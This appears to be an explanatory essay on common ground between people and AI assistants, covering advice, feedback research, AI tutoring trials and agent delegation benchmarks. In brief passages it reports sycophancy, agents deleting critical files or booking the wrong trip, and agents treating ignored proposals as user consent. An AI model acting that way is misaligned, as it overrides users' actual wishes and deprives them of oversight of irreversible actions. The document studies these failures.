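Shared vocabulary in a team is weak evidence that the members understand each other, because they may all have picked it up from the same assistant. If an assistant calls a half-finished job "ready", everyone on the team may start using the word but interpret it differently. It would be safer for the assistant to use the team's existing terms.

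But the pull on attention could be useful. Groups with a hidden profile fail because they don't discuss what only one member knows. If mentioning something is enough to get a team talking about it, an assistant with only part of the information might still help by asking, "Does anyone know something about Birch that hasn't come up yet?" Neither experiment tested this.

### An order of steps for advice

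These results suggest four steps for an assistant that is about to give advice. The evidence for them is uneven.

1. State the situation assumed. For the thickened paint, this could be "I'm assuming this is a water-based paint that you haven't thinned yet." This step has the most direct evidence. Plain descriptions of the chosen piece helped people reject wrong moves in the block puzzle, although they were judging recorded games.
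2. Name the fact that would change the advice. "If the label says to clean your brushes with white spirit, don't use water." The evidence for this is indirect. Interviews made the Fitbit assistants more accurate, but Breda and colleagues didn't test advice that names the deciding fact. Models may also be bad at finding it. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports on 32 models that could request missing clinical information. They averaged 67 per cent on the diagnosis but only 44 per cent on weighing it against the alternatives, which is the skill this step needs.
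3. Give the advice, preferably as one action. "Stir in a spoonful of water." The people in the Oxford experiment chose badly among the models' suggestions, which is a reason to make a recommendation instead of offering a list. Bean and colleagues didn't compare the two.
4. Say how to check it. "Try it on a little paint in a jar lid first, and stop if it goes lumpy." The support here is mostly theoretical, from the proofs about sensing progress and the break-even arithmetic. How often people would actually carry out the check is another matter.

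None of these experiments tested the steps together or in this order. The assumption comes first so that the woman can stop reading as soon as she sees the words "water-based". But in an emergency, the advice should come first. Someone with a sudden, terrible headache and a stiff neck needs to read "get emergency help now" before the assistant's assumptions.

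## Correcting a person's work

Correcting work a person has already done takes more context than advising her on what to do next, because the assistant also has to know what she was trying to do and why it went wrong.

Suppose the woman with the thickened enamel sends the assistant a photograph of lumpy paint. If the lumps are in a jar lid, she may be testing the water on a spoonful and have made no mistake. If they are in the tin, she may have misread the label and thought the paint was water-based, or she may know it is an enamel and believe that water thins any paint. Telling her "That's an oil-based paint" would correct the misreading but not the belief, so she could ruin the next tin in the same way.

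### One wrong answer from two mistakes

Two children, Ana and Ben, both write 42 − 17 = 35. The right answer is 25.

- Ana takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column. She works out 7 − 2 = 5 and 4 − 1 = 3.
- Ben borrows a ten to turn the 2 into 12, but forgets to reduce the 4 to 3. He works out 12 − 7 = 5 and 4 − 1 = 3.

Ben needs to hear "take one off the tens". If Ana hears the same advice, she gets 3 − 1 = 2 in the tens column and still has 7 − 2 = 5 in the units, so she writes 25. Her answer is now right, so both she and the assistant have reason to think she understands. But on 43 − 17 the same method gives her 24 instead of 26. If she takes one off the tens every time, she will also get 21 for 48 − 17, which she could do correctly before.

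Ana needs to hear that she should subtract the bottom digit from the top one, and borrow a ten when the top one is smaller. Ben already does this. If he gets Ana's correction, he will check his units column, find nothing wrong, and either stick with 35 or start to doubt the step he got right.

One more sum would show which child has which problem. On 43 − 17, Ana's original method gives 34 and Ben's gives 36. If u is the top units digit and v is the larger one below it, Ana writes v − u and Ben writes 10 + u − v. These are equal only when v − u = 5, as with 2 and 7, so both methods gave the same answer to the first sum. The assistant could also ask each child to explain their working. Telling them only that the answer is wrong would leave both to guess what to change, as it did for signallers in the word game.

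### What the learner has to know already

The closest claim to a minimum in education research concerns the learner's knowledge. In *The Power of Feedback*, Hattie and Timperley (2007) hold that feedback "can only build on something" and is of little use to a student who has learned nothing yet. They think it works best on faulty interpretations, such as Ana's and Ben's. A child who has never seen subtraction needs a lesson, because "take one off the tens" would mean nothing to her. Hattie and Timperley add that feedback may feel threatening to a student who doesn't understand the material at all, so giving it too early could do harm as well as waste time.

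This minimum is separate from the minimum of shared context. Ana knows enough to use a correction, but an assistant that mistakes her problem for Ben's will still mislead her. The evidence for the claim is fairly thin. Hattie and Timperley rely partly on a 1977 review in which Kulhavy argues that feedback on unfamiliar material "should have little effect" because the student can't connect it to anything. They also cite a study in which poor presentation explained weak feedback more often than gaps in the students' knowledge did.

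Their review does include a clear case of mismatched goals. Teachers may ask a class to create a mood in a story and then comment on spelling, presentation and length. The comments may all be correct, but they don't help the students create a mood.

### When feedback lowers performance

Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi collected 607 measured effects of feedback in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996). Compared with control groups, feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, which puts the average person who received it ahead of about 66 per cent of those who didn't. But more than a third of the interventions made performance worse. Hattie and Timperley, summarising the same work, count 470 effects, which average 0.38 and of which 32 per cent are negative.

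Kluger and DeNisi found that chance could not explain the negative effects, and neither could whether the feedback was favourable or unfavourable. Their explanation is that feedback moves a person's attention. It can direct attention to how to do the task, to how hard the person is trying, or to the person's opinion of herself, and it works less well the closer it gets to the self. Hattie and Timperley reproduce some of the comparisons:

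| Comparison | Average effect | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for the task | with praise: 0.09 | without: 0.34 |
| Threat to self-esteem | much: 0.08 | little: 0.47 |
| Feedback designed to discourage | yes: −0.14 | no: 0.33 |
| Feedback on changes since earlier attempts | yes: 0.55 | no: 0.28 |
| Task complexity | very complex: 0.03 | not complex: 0.55 |

These results show that feedback can be worse than no feedback, but they don't show that missing context is the reason. A correction can be accurate and easy to understand and still lower performance if it makes someone worry about looking stupid. Misdiagnosis may partly explain the result for complex tasks, which can go wrong in more ways, but another possible explanation is that worry leaves less attention for the work.

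In the meta-analysis *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) combined 994 effects from 435 studies in education and found that 17 per cent were negative, a smaller share than in the 1996 analysis. This may be partly because many of the studies in the 1996 analysis took place outside classrooms. The average effect was 0.48 after they removed extreme values, well below the 0.79 in Hattie and Timperley's review. Publication bias may have inflated even this lower average, since effects were larger in journal articles than in dissertations.

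The more useful change was separating feedback by kind. Rewards and punishments had an average effect of 0.24, and corrections with the right answer 0.46. Feedback that also covered how students managed their own learning had an effect of 0.99, though this figure comes from only 42 effects. Clearing House Unterricht's *Lernen in technologiegestützten Lernumgebungen* (2026) reports a similar pattern from Cai and colleagues' 2023 meta-analysis of learning with technology. The effect was 0.23 for telling students whether they were right, 0.36 for giving them the right answer and 0.69 for explaining it.

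Students learn more from an explanation than from a verdict, whether or not the explanation fits their mistake, so these comparisons can't show how much of the gain comes from a better diagnosis. More explanation isn't always better. Hattie and Timperley describe an experiment in which students who saw only the correct answer later did better than students who also read why each of the four other options was wrong. The researchers suggested that the extra text made the errors more memorable. It also seems likely that most of that text covered mistakes a given student hadn't made.

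### Whether models can tell why an answer is wrong

Noticing a mistake and diagnosing it seem to be different skills. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) tested how well small open models could match each of 220 mathematical errors to one of 55 misconceptions. Qwen3.5-9B did best, with 54.5 per cent correct, compared with about 2 per cent for guessing. Mistral-7B was best at detecting whether there was a mistake, but it never diagnosed more than 25.5 per cent correctly. Larger models may well do better, but a tutor that acted on all of Qwen's diagnoses would address the wrong misconception for nearly half of these errors.

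Seeing more of a student's reasoning should help an assistant identify the misconception, because an answer alone, such as 35, fits several. *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (2026) therefore uses conversations in which a tutor asks about the student's answer. Its system generates possible misconceptions, retrieves similar ones from a list and ranks them. It diagnosed misconceptions better than the baselines. In the tests for *MisconceptDialogue*, however, the same method raised Mistral's accuracy from 7.7 to 25.5 per cent but slightly lowered Qwen's, from 54.5 to 51.8 per cent.

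A correct diagnosis should also predict what the student will do next, such as whether they will write 34 or 36 for 43 − 17. *MalruleLib* (2026) turns misconceptions into small programs that produce wrong answers step by step, so a researcher can apply one misconception to differently worded problems and check whether a model follows it. The models tested were less accurate at reasoning through misconceptions than through correct methods.

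The hardest case is probably a right answer with bad reasoning, like Ana's 25. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) notes that questions about procedures are especially prone to this, because a rule learned by rote can produce the right result without understanding. Such cases are also rare. In *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), 60 per cent of 20,964 real responses to 15 questions were right with sound reasoning, and only 1.6 per cent were right with flawed reasoning.

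With numbers like these, even a good detector would often correct students who had done nothing wrong. Suppose it caught 90 per cent of the flawed reasoning and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the sound reasoning. Out of 10,000 responses, it would flag 144 students with a misconception and 300 without one. *The Correct Answer Trap* also lets models grade a right answer as "needs clarification" when the explanation is too brief to judge. The explanations averaged 16 words, so a tutor may need to use this grade often.

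A wrong correction does less harm if the student can spot it. *AI and learning*, an article in the University of Vienna's magazine Rudolphina, describes early results in which students could still learn from faulty AI feedback as long as they noticed the mistakes. Ben has a fair chance of noticing, because he knows he borrowed a ten. Nothing alerts Ana to the wrong correction, because it led her to the right answer.

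### Trials of AI tutors

The results of AI tutoring trials conflict. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) calls the evidence so far discouraging. It describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. An unrestricted chatbot reduced what they learned. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed this harm, but its students learned no more than those who practised with a textbook and notes. A two-year trial of Khanmigo, another AI tutor, in 18 middle schools had a similar result.

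The harm from the unrestricted chatbot probably has more to do with goals than with diagnosis. A student who wants to finish her homework and a teacher who wants her to learn from it need different things from the same assistant. Someone adding up household bills usually just wants the right total.

Other trials are more encouraging. In *StudentBench* (2026), 2,383 people prepared for parts of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study, with one of 13 AI tutors, a human tutor or no tutor. Average gains with AI tutors were statistically equivalent to those with human tutors. In the quantitative sections, people using several of the AI tutors gained more on average than those with human tutors, while in the verbal sections, people with human tutors had the highest average gain.

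*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) comes closest to comparing different amounts of context. In British classrooms, some students who needed help got a prewritten hint. Others chatted with a human tutor, or with Google's LearnLM while a human tutor checked its messages. Students who got only the hint scored 56 per cent on a measure of how well they applied their learning to new problems. Both tutored groups scored higher, and students tutored by LearnLM probably did better than those tutored by humans alone.

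Unlike a fixed hint, a tutor can respond to what a student says. But the tutored students also got more teaching and encouragement, so their advantage doesn't show how much seeing a student's reasoning helps. Human supervision also makes it harder to tell what LearnLM would have achieved by itself, although the supervisors approved the vast majority of its messages.

Averages across many studies are inconclusive. Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback*, combined 41 studies and found no significant difference in learning between AI and human feedback. But their confidence interval ran from −0.11 to 0.60, so the difference could still be sizeable. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, which covers 67 meta-analyses, found strong evidence of severe publication bias.

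### Correcting reviewers with the paper in view

Peer review gives an assistant unusually good context, because the review and the paper it describes are both written down. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested AI feedback on reviews at ICLR 2025, a large AI conference. Their system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received the text of each paper and review, but not the reviewer's scores. It could flag vague comments for reviewers to make more specific, point out where the paper already answered a question, or suggest more polite wording.

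The researchers randomly assigned about half of 44,831 reviews to receive feedback. Of the reviewers who got it, 26.6 per cent revised their reviews, compared with 9.4 per cent in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the effect, because the system sent nothing to some reviewers in the feedback group, mostly those whose reviews were already good. If none of those reviewers made changes, the rate for the whole group was 22.4 per cent.

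Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 per cent of the time. But the sample included only reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions they received. The feedback had no significant effect on how often papers were accepted.

Even with both documents, the system rarely corrected a misunderstanding. Thakkar and colleagues had required it to be certain of the error and to quote the passage that proved it, so it mostly asked for more detail. An assistant that doesn't know what the reviewer has in mind can safely ask "Which part of the experimental setup is missing?", but it can't safely say "You have misread the setup."

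In one exchange, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama. The system replied that the paper appeared to include results for Llama 2-7B, and asked whether this answered the question. The reviewer changed the comment to ask about Llama 3 with a particular dataset. The system could find the Llama results in the paper, but it could not tell whether the reviewer had missed them or wanted different ones.

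The studies look quite different side by side:

| Source of feedback | What it could respond to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed hint in the British trial | the question only | 56% on new problems |
| LearnLM with human supervision | the question and the student's messages | better than the hint |
| GPT-4 tutor limited to hints | the question and the student's messages | no better than a textbook and notes |
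| ICLR system | the full text of the paper and the review | 26.6% of recipients revised, against 9.4% of controls |

The studies differ in too many other ways to be read as a scale on which more context produces better corrections. A reviewer can add a sentence without learning anything, while the tutoring trials measured what students learned. The reviewers were also experts, so they already had the knowledge that Hattie and Timperley think feedback needs. The tutoring results depend on the comparison, since a textbook is harder to outperform than a single hint.

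A fair test would use one tutor and one group of learners, and hide the working of a random half from the tutor. A third group would get no feedback. In their review *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) found much less evidence on fitting help to the learner's state than on the quality of the tutoring itself. They also warn that a tutor may infer a student's state without changing how it teaches.

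### When the person objects

An assistant can drop a valid correction because the person disagrees. Researchers call this tendency to go along with a user's opinions sycophancy. Never backing down would be just as bad, because the person may know something the assistant doesn't.

How far an objection should move the assistant depends on how much likelier people are to make it when the correction is wrong. If r is the chance of hearing the objection when the correction is right, and w is the chance when it is wrong, then

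new odds that the correction is right = old odds × r/w.

Suppose an assistant is 95 per cent sure that a date in someone's essay is wrong, and the writer replies, "No, it's right." If people reject 30 per cent of correct corrections and 60 per cent of incorrect ones this way, the assistant should still be about 90 per cent sure. Hattie and Timperley cite research showing that people tend to reject or ignore negative accounts of their behaviour that differ from their own, so a bare denial may be even weaker evidence than in this example, and repeating it adds little.

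An objection can be strong evidence about why someone made a mistake. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Ana is making Ben's mistake, and tells her to take one off the tens. She replies, "But I didn't borrow anything." If one in ten children making Ben's mistake would say this, and eight in ten making a different one would, the chance that Ana is making Ben's mistake drops to 16 per cent. The assistant should change its explanation, but Ana's answer of 35 is still wrong.

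The same applies to the woman with the lumpy paint. If she replies that she has always thinned her paint with water, the assistant should keep telling her not to add any more. But if she replies that the label says to clean the brushes with water, it should reconsider whether the paint is an enamel.

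## Delegating tasks between people and AI agents

The woman with the lumpy paint could object to a correction because she read it before acting on it. People lose that chance when they delegate to an agent, an AI system that acts by itself, for example by running code, sending emails or buying things. If she had told an agent to order thinner for her, she might not have found out until the parcel arrived that the agent had chosen thinner for the wrong paint.

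Delegation needs more shared context than advice or correction. In a conversation, a person can supply a missing fact when it comes up, but when she delegates a task, she has to supply it in advance or rely on the agent to ask for it. In the meantime, every step may build on the same misunderstanding. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) warns that agents have more room to misread users' intentions because people oversee them less.

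### What to agree before handing over

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes twelve problems that make it hard for people and agents to establish common ground. Three concern what the person must convey: the goal, their preferences, and what the agent should do differently next time. Five concern what the agent must convey: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, what side effects it has caused, and whether it achieved the goal. The other four apply in both directions and include how much detail to give and which past conversations still matter.

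In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to plan a business trip and gives it the destination, preferred airlines and meeting times. The agent plans a holiday instead. It books scenic flights with several layovers and a luxury resort far from the meeting, and adds guided tours. To prevent this, the two would have to agree on five things before the agent starts:

| To agree | What the user could have said |
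|---|---|
| The goal | "Get me to the client's office on time and rested, then home." |
| The limits | "Spend at most £900, and get me there the evening before." |
| What the agent may not touch | "Don't move anything in my calendar or use my air miles." |
| When to stop and ask | "Ask me before you book anything non-refundable." |
| How to judge success | "I land by 8 pm, and the hotel is a short walk from the office." |

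A good current model would probably infer most of the first row from the word "business", but it could not infer the rule about air miles. The last row also helps the user, who can check the itinerary against it in a minute without repeating the search.

The middle rows matter most when the agent can do something irreversible. In another of Bansal and colleagues' examples, an agent managing server storage deletes files nobody has opened for a while, including critical project documents the user had meant to review first. Under the break-even rule, the agent would need to be nearly certain before making a deletion like this. But an agent can also check in too often. A third user gets dozens of updates a day about scheduled social media posts and overlooks the one about a post that will now coincide with a sensitive event. Most of these examples are hypothetical, so they don't show how often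 such problems occur.

Agents seem to neglect constraints and validation when they plan for themselves. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares coding agents' work with reference plans. Claude Code covered 80 per cent of the expected points about where to edit, 65 per cent about how to edit, and 42 per cent about constraints and validation. Two other agents scored lower, but their scores fell in the same order across the three categories. An agent can respect a constraint it never mentions, but the person still has good reason to write the constraints and validation steps herself.

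### Tests with details removed

Researchers have measured the effect of missing details by removing information from tasks that agents can solve. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten 500 reports of real software problems. Agents worked from the full report, the short one, or the short one with access to a simulated user who had the full report. When the prompt required them to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of the success rate it had with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 per cent. Without such a prompt, the models almost never asked. Qwen 3 Coder asked nothing even when told that questions were critical to success.

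Those models are now old, but three later tests have a similar design:

- Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed one or two pieces of information from tasks such as looking something up with online tools.
- Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, put three to five gaps in each task, most of which come to light only once the agent has started work.
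- Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, adapted 100 real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent interviews a simulated client and then builds the software without further contact.

| Test | Model | Details missing, no questions | Details missing, questions allowed | Full details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, online tools | Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 100% |
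| Trinh and colleagues, databases | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% or less | 39% | 91% |
| Trinh and colleagues, software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% or less | 9% | 69% |
| Li and colleagues, freelance jobs | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Li and colleagues, freelance jobs | GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

In the first three rows, a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. Asking helps in every row but never makes up for all the missing information.

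The sizes of the gains are hard to compare. In the test by Trinh and colleagues, an agent that closes three gaps out of four still fails the task. In the freelance jobs, software passes only if its inputs and outputs match what the acceptance tests expect, and an agent that can't talk to the client may have no way to know what those are. Some of the jump from 6 to 49 per cent may therefore come from learning these technical details rather than from better understanding what the client wanted. The prompt also told agents to clarify such details, so the result shows how much asking questions helps, but not whether agents would ask without being told. The strongest model in the freelance test, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67 per cent of the jobs after interviewing the client.

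The kind of information that is missing also matters. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37 to 42 per cent of the tool tasks when the goal, a constraint or an input was missing, but 92 per cent when only background knowledge was missing. Only about a dozen tasks seem to have lacked just background knowledge, but the difference is what one would expect of a model with plenty of communal common ground and little personal common ground.

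Giving an agent a vague detail can be worse than leaving the detail out. Pu and colleagues found that a phrase like "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong guesses, while deleting the phrase could make it easier to notice that information was missing. Someone who writes "book a reasonable hotel" may think she has set a limit, but the agent still has to guess what it is.

### Questions that nobody could ask at the start

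An agent that has to ask all its questions at the handover is likely to miss gaps it would find while working. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the description of each database task, it found 11 per cent of the gaps, compared with 61 per cent when it could explore the database. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" looks complete until the agent opens the data and finds that nothing defines "quick". People have the same trouble. In the real client conversations behind the freelance jobs, nearly a third of the requirements missing from the first request came up after the first quarter of the conversation.

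This is why the list includes when to stop and ask. But waiting for gaps to appear is risky, because some answers lose their value quickly. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, the researchers also supplied the missing fact themselves at fixed points in the work. These are the results for tasks with online tools, again counting success in any of three attempts:

| Missing fact | Never supplied | After 10% of the work | After 50% | After 90% | Supplied at the start |
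|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| An input, such as which file to use | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |

An agent can sometimes find the right file by looking around, but the goal shapes nearly every step, so an agent that learns it halfway through has mostly done the wrong work. The samples were small, and the dip to 25 per cent could be chance. But GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked their first questions about halfway through, which is far too late if the goal is missing.

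An agent can get an answer from a client and still misunderstand it. Li and colleagues quizzed each agent on the client's requirements after the interview, in a separate run so that the quiz couldn't help with the work. Agents answered wrongly on 3 to 6 per cent of the requirements that the client had fully explained. An agent's software met a requirement 86 to 91 per cent of the time when the agent answered the question about it correctly, and 34 to 68 per cent of the time when it answered wrongly. A person could check an agent's understanding by asking it two or three questions about the job before letting it start, such as what it would do if the only direct flight cost £950.

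### Work that builds on a mistake

People who delegate one job often delegate the next before checking the first. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests. Each agent started every new request with the code left from the previous request, without being told whether its earlier work had passed the hidden tests. On average, the agents completed 95 per cent of the requests when given them individually, but only 51 per cent of the chains.

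That drop is less dramatic than it looks, because twenty independent requests, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, would all succeed only 36 per cent of the time. Better evidence that errors compound is that requests failed about twice as often when they started from broken code. Some of those requests were harder anyway, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when the agent started from the original developers' code.

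Telling the agent only that its work had failed, and giving it one chance to repair it, raised the completion rate for chains to 59 per cent. Repaired mistakes no longer harmed later requests. This feedback probably helps here, unlike in the word game, because the agent has a full specification and can inspect its own code to find the mistake. More specific feedback was still better. For the two models tested on this, naming the failing tests once worked about as well as three rounds of saying only that the work had failed.

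The agents were poor substitutes for an outside check. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether finished code was correct, the models were right 53 per cent of the time. False alarms did little damage, because about 98 per cent of needless repairs left the code working. The tests covered whether the code met a written specification, so they would miss a misunderstanding about what the user wanted. Only the user can catch that, preferably before asking for the next piece of work.

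### How often agents ask and people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports data on real use of Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026. The agent typically worked for about 45 seconds between messages from the user. The longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted at least about 25 minutes in the autumn and more than 45 minutes by January. As tasks became more complex, the agent stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

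| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
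| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they wanted | 5% |

People supplied context or corrections in nearly a third of the interruptions, so they were often providing information that the agent had not asked for, or not in time. Claude itself classified the reasons for the interruptions, and nobody measured whether Claude stopped at the right moments.

New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every action to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible, although people who stay with a tool for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

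How often an agent asks questions also depends on what it is told about the person's availability. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting for questions or that the user was very busy. Over the same number of runs, it asked 266 questions when the user was waiting and 124 when the user was busy. The benefit from asking fell by about a third, from 25.6 to 16.7 points on a measure of partial progress. A busy person might well accept that loss in exchange for about half as many questions.

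### A fact about the user and an agreement with the user

Agents that work for someone over months keep notes, which can mix up facts about the person with agreements between the person and the agent. "She prefers oil-based enamel" is a fact that helps an agent choose a tin but doesn't give it permission to buy one. "Order more enamel when she runs low" is an agreement, and it holds only if one of them proposed it and the other accepted. In Clark and Brennan's terms, a proposal without an acceptance is an incomplete contribution.

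In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether agents distinguish what they know about a user from what the user has agreed to. They wrote 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as turning down cold sales pitches without asking. In one version the user accepts the proposal, and in another the user ignores it and moves on. In the sales example, a pitch arrives weeks later in the simulated history. An agent passes only if it declines the pitch when the user had accepted the arrangement and asks the user when they had ignored it.

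Across four models and six ways of handling memory, the best pass rate was 23 per cent. An agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to act or ask would pass about 25 per cent of the time, so these agents barely distinguished acceptance from silence. When the user had accepted an arrangement only for certain situations, even the best agent acted within those limits and asked outside them in just 43 per cent of cases.

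The information can disappear when the software writes the memory, when it retrieves it, or when the agent acts. The weakest stage varied by memory system. In LangMem, 46 per cent of the errors arose in writing, while in A-Mem, 55 per cent arose in retrieval. But compressing the conversation into memory explains only part of the problem. Agents that had the entire conversation in front of them passed only 3 to 14 per cent of the time, and in 71 per cent of their errors the evidence was visible to them.

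Better memory could make things worse. When Chen and colleagues added the text of the assistant's proposals to one system's memories, the model Qwen carried out proposals the user had ignored 53 per cent of the time, up from 26 per cent. When two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored ignored proposals, they nearly always recorded them as confirmed information or as facts about the user. In these cases the assistant mistakes its own suggestion for the user's instruction, and the user has no reason to suspect that the assistant thinks they agreed.

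Chen and colleagues built a ledger that records who proposed what, whether the other party accepted and where the arrangement applies. Software checked the ledger before any consequential action. With the full conversation available, this raised the pass rate from 6 to 56 per cent for the model DeepSeek and from 13 to 49 per cent for Qwen.

These were small models with invented histories, and larger ones may do better. Acceptance is also less clear in real chats. In one sample, users accepted 41 per cent of assistants' proposals only implicitly and did not take up another 24 per cent, and agents treated the two groups much alike. As with any grounding criterion, the evidence of acceptance an agent needs should depend on the action. Silence may be enough for a new shopping list layout, but an agent should have a clear yes before it spends the user's money.

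### Who should do which part

To decide which tasks to hand over, people need to know what they themselves are good at. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, using an image classification task in which the AI was more accurate than the people. The pair did better than the AI alone when the AI could pass images to people, even if the people were not especially good at the task, but not when people could pass images to the AI.

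Distrust of the AI didn't explain this. People tried to follow a sensible strategy, but they misjudged which images they would get right. Some invented figures show how much that matters. Suppose a person classifies 70 per cent of images correctly and the AI 80 per cent, and the person passes on half of them:

- If she keeps the half on which she is 95 per cent accurate and passes on the half on which she is 45 per cent accurate, the pair gets 87.5 per cent right.
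- If she can't tell the halves apart and chooses at random, the pair gets 75 per cent right, and she would have done better to pass on everything.

The AI in that experiment delegated well because its confidence helped predict its errors. This isn't always true of today's agents. An agent whose confidence predicted its errors as poorly as GPT-4.1's did in the block puzzle would pass many of the wrong cases to people.

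Agents already delegate to people in small ways. About a third of Claude Code's stops were to get test results, diagnostic information or access that only the user could provide. The handover list also applies when an agent delegates to a person, and the agent has to consider what the person can do. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that one model, Deepseek-v2, wasted turns on questions about code that a user often couldn't answer, while the Claude Sonnet models looked through the code first and asked about what they couldn't find there. Simulated users supplied the answers in all these benchmarks, so we can't tell from the results how often real people misunderstand an agent's request. If an agent needs to know what is in the tin, it should ask the woman to photograph the cleaning instructions on the label, because if it just asks her to check the paint, she might photograph the lumps instead.
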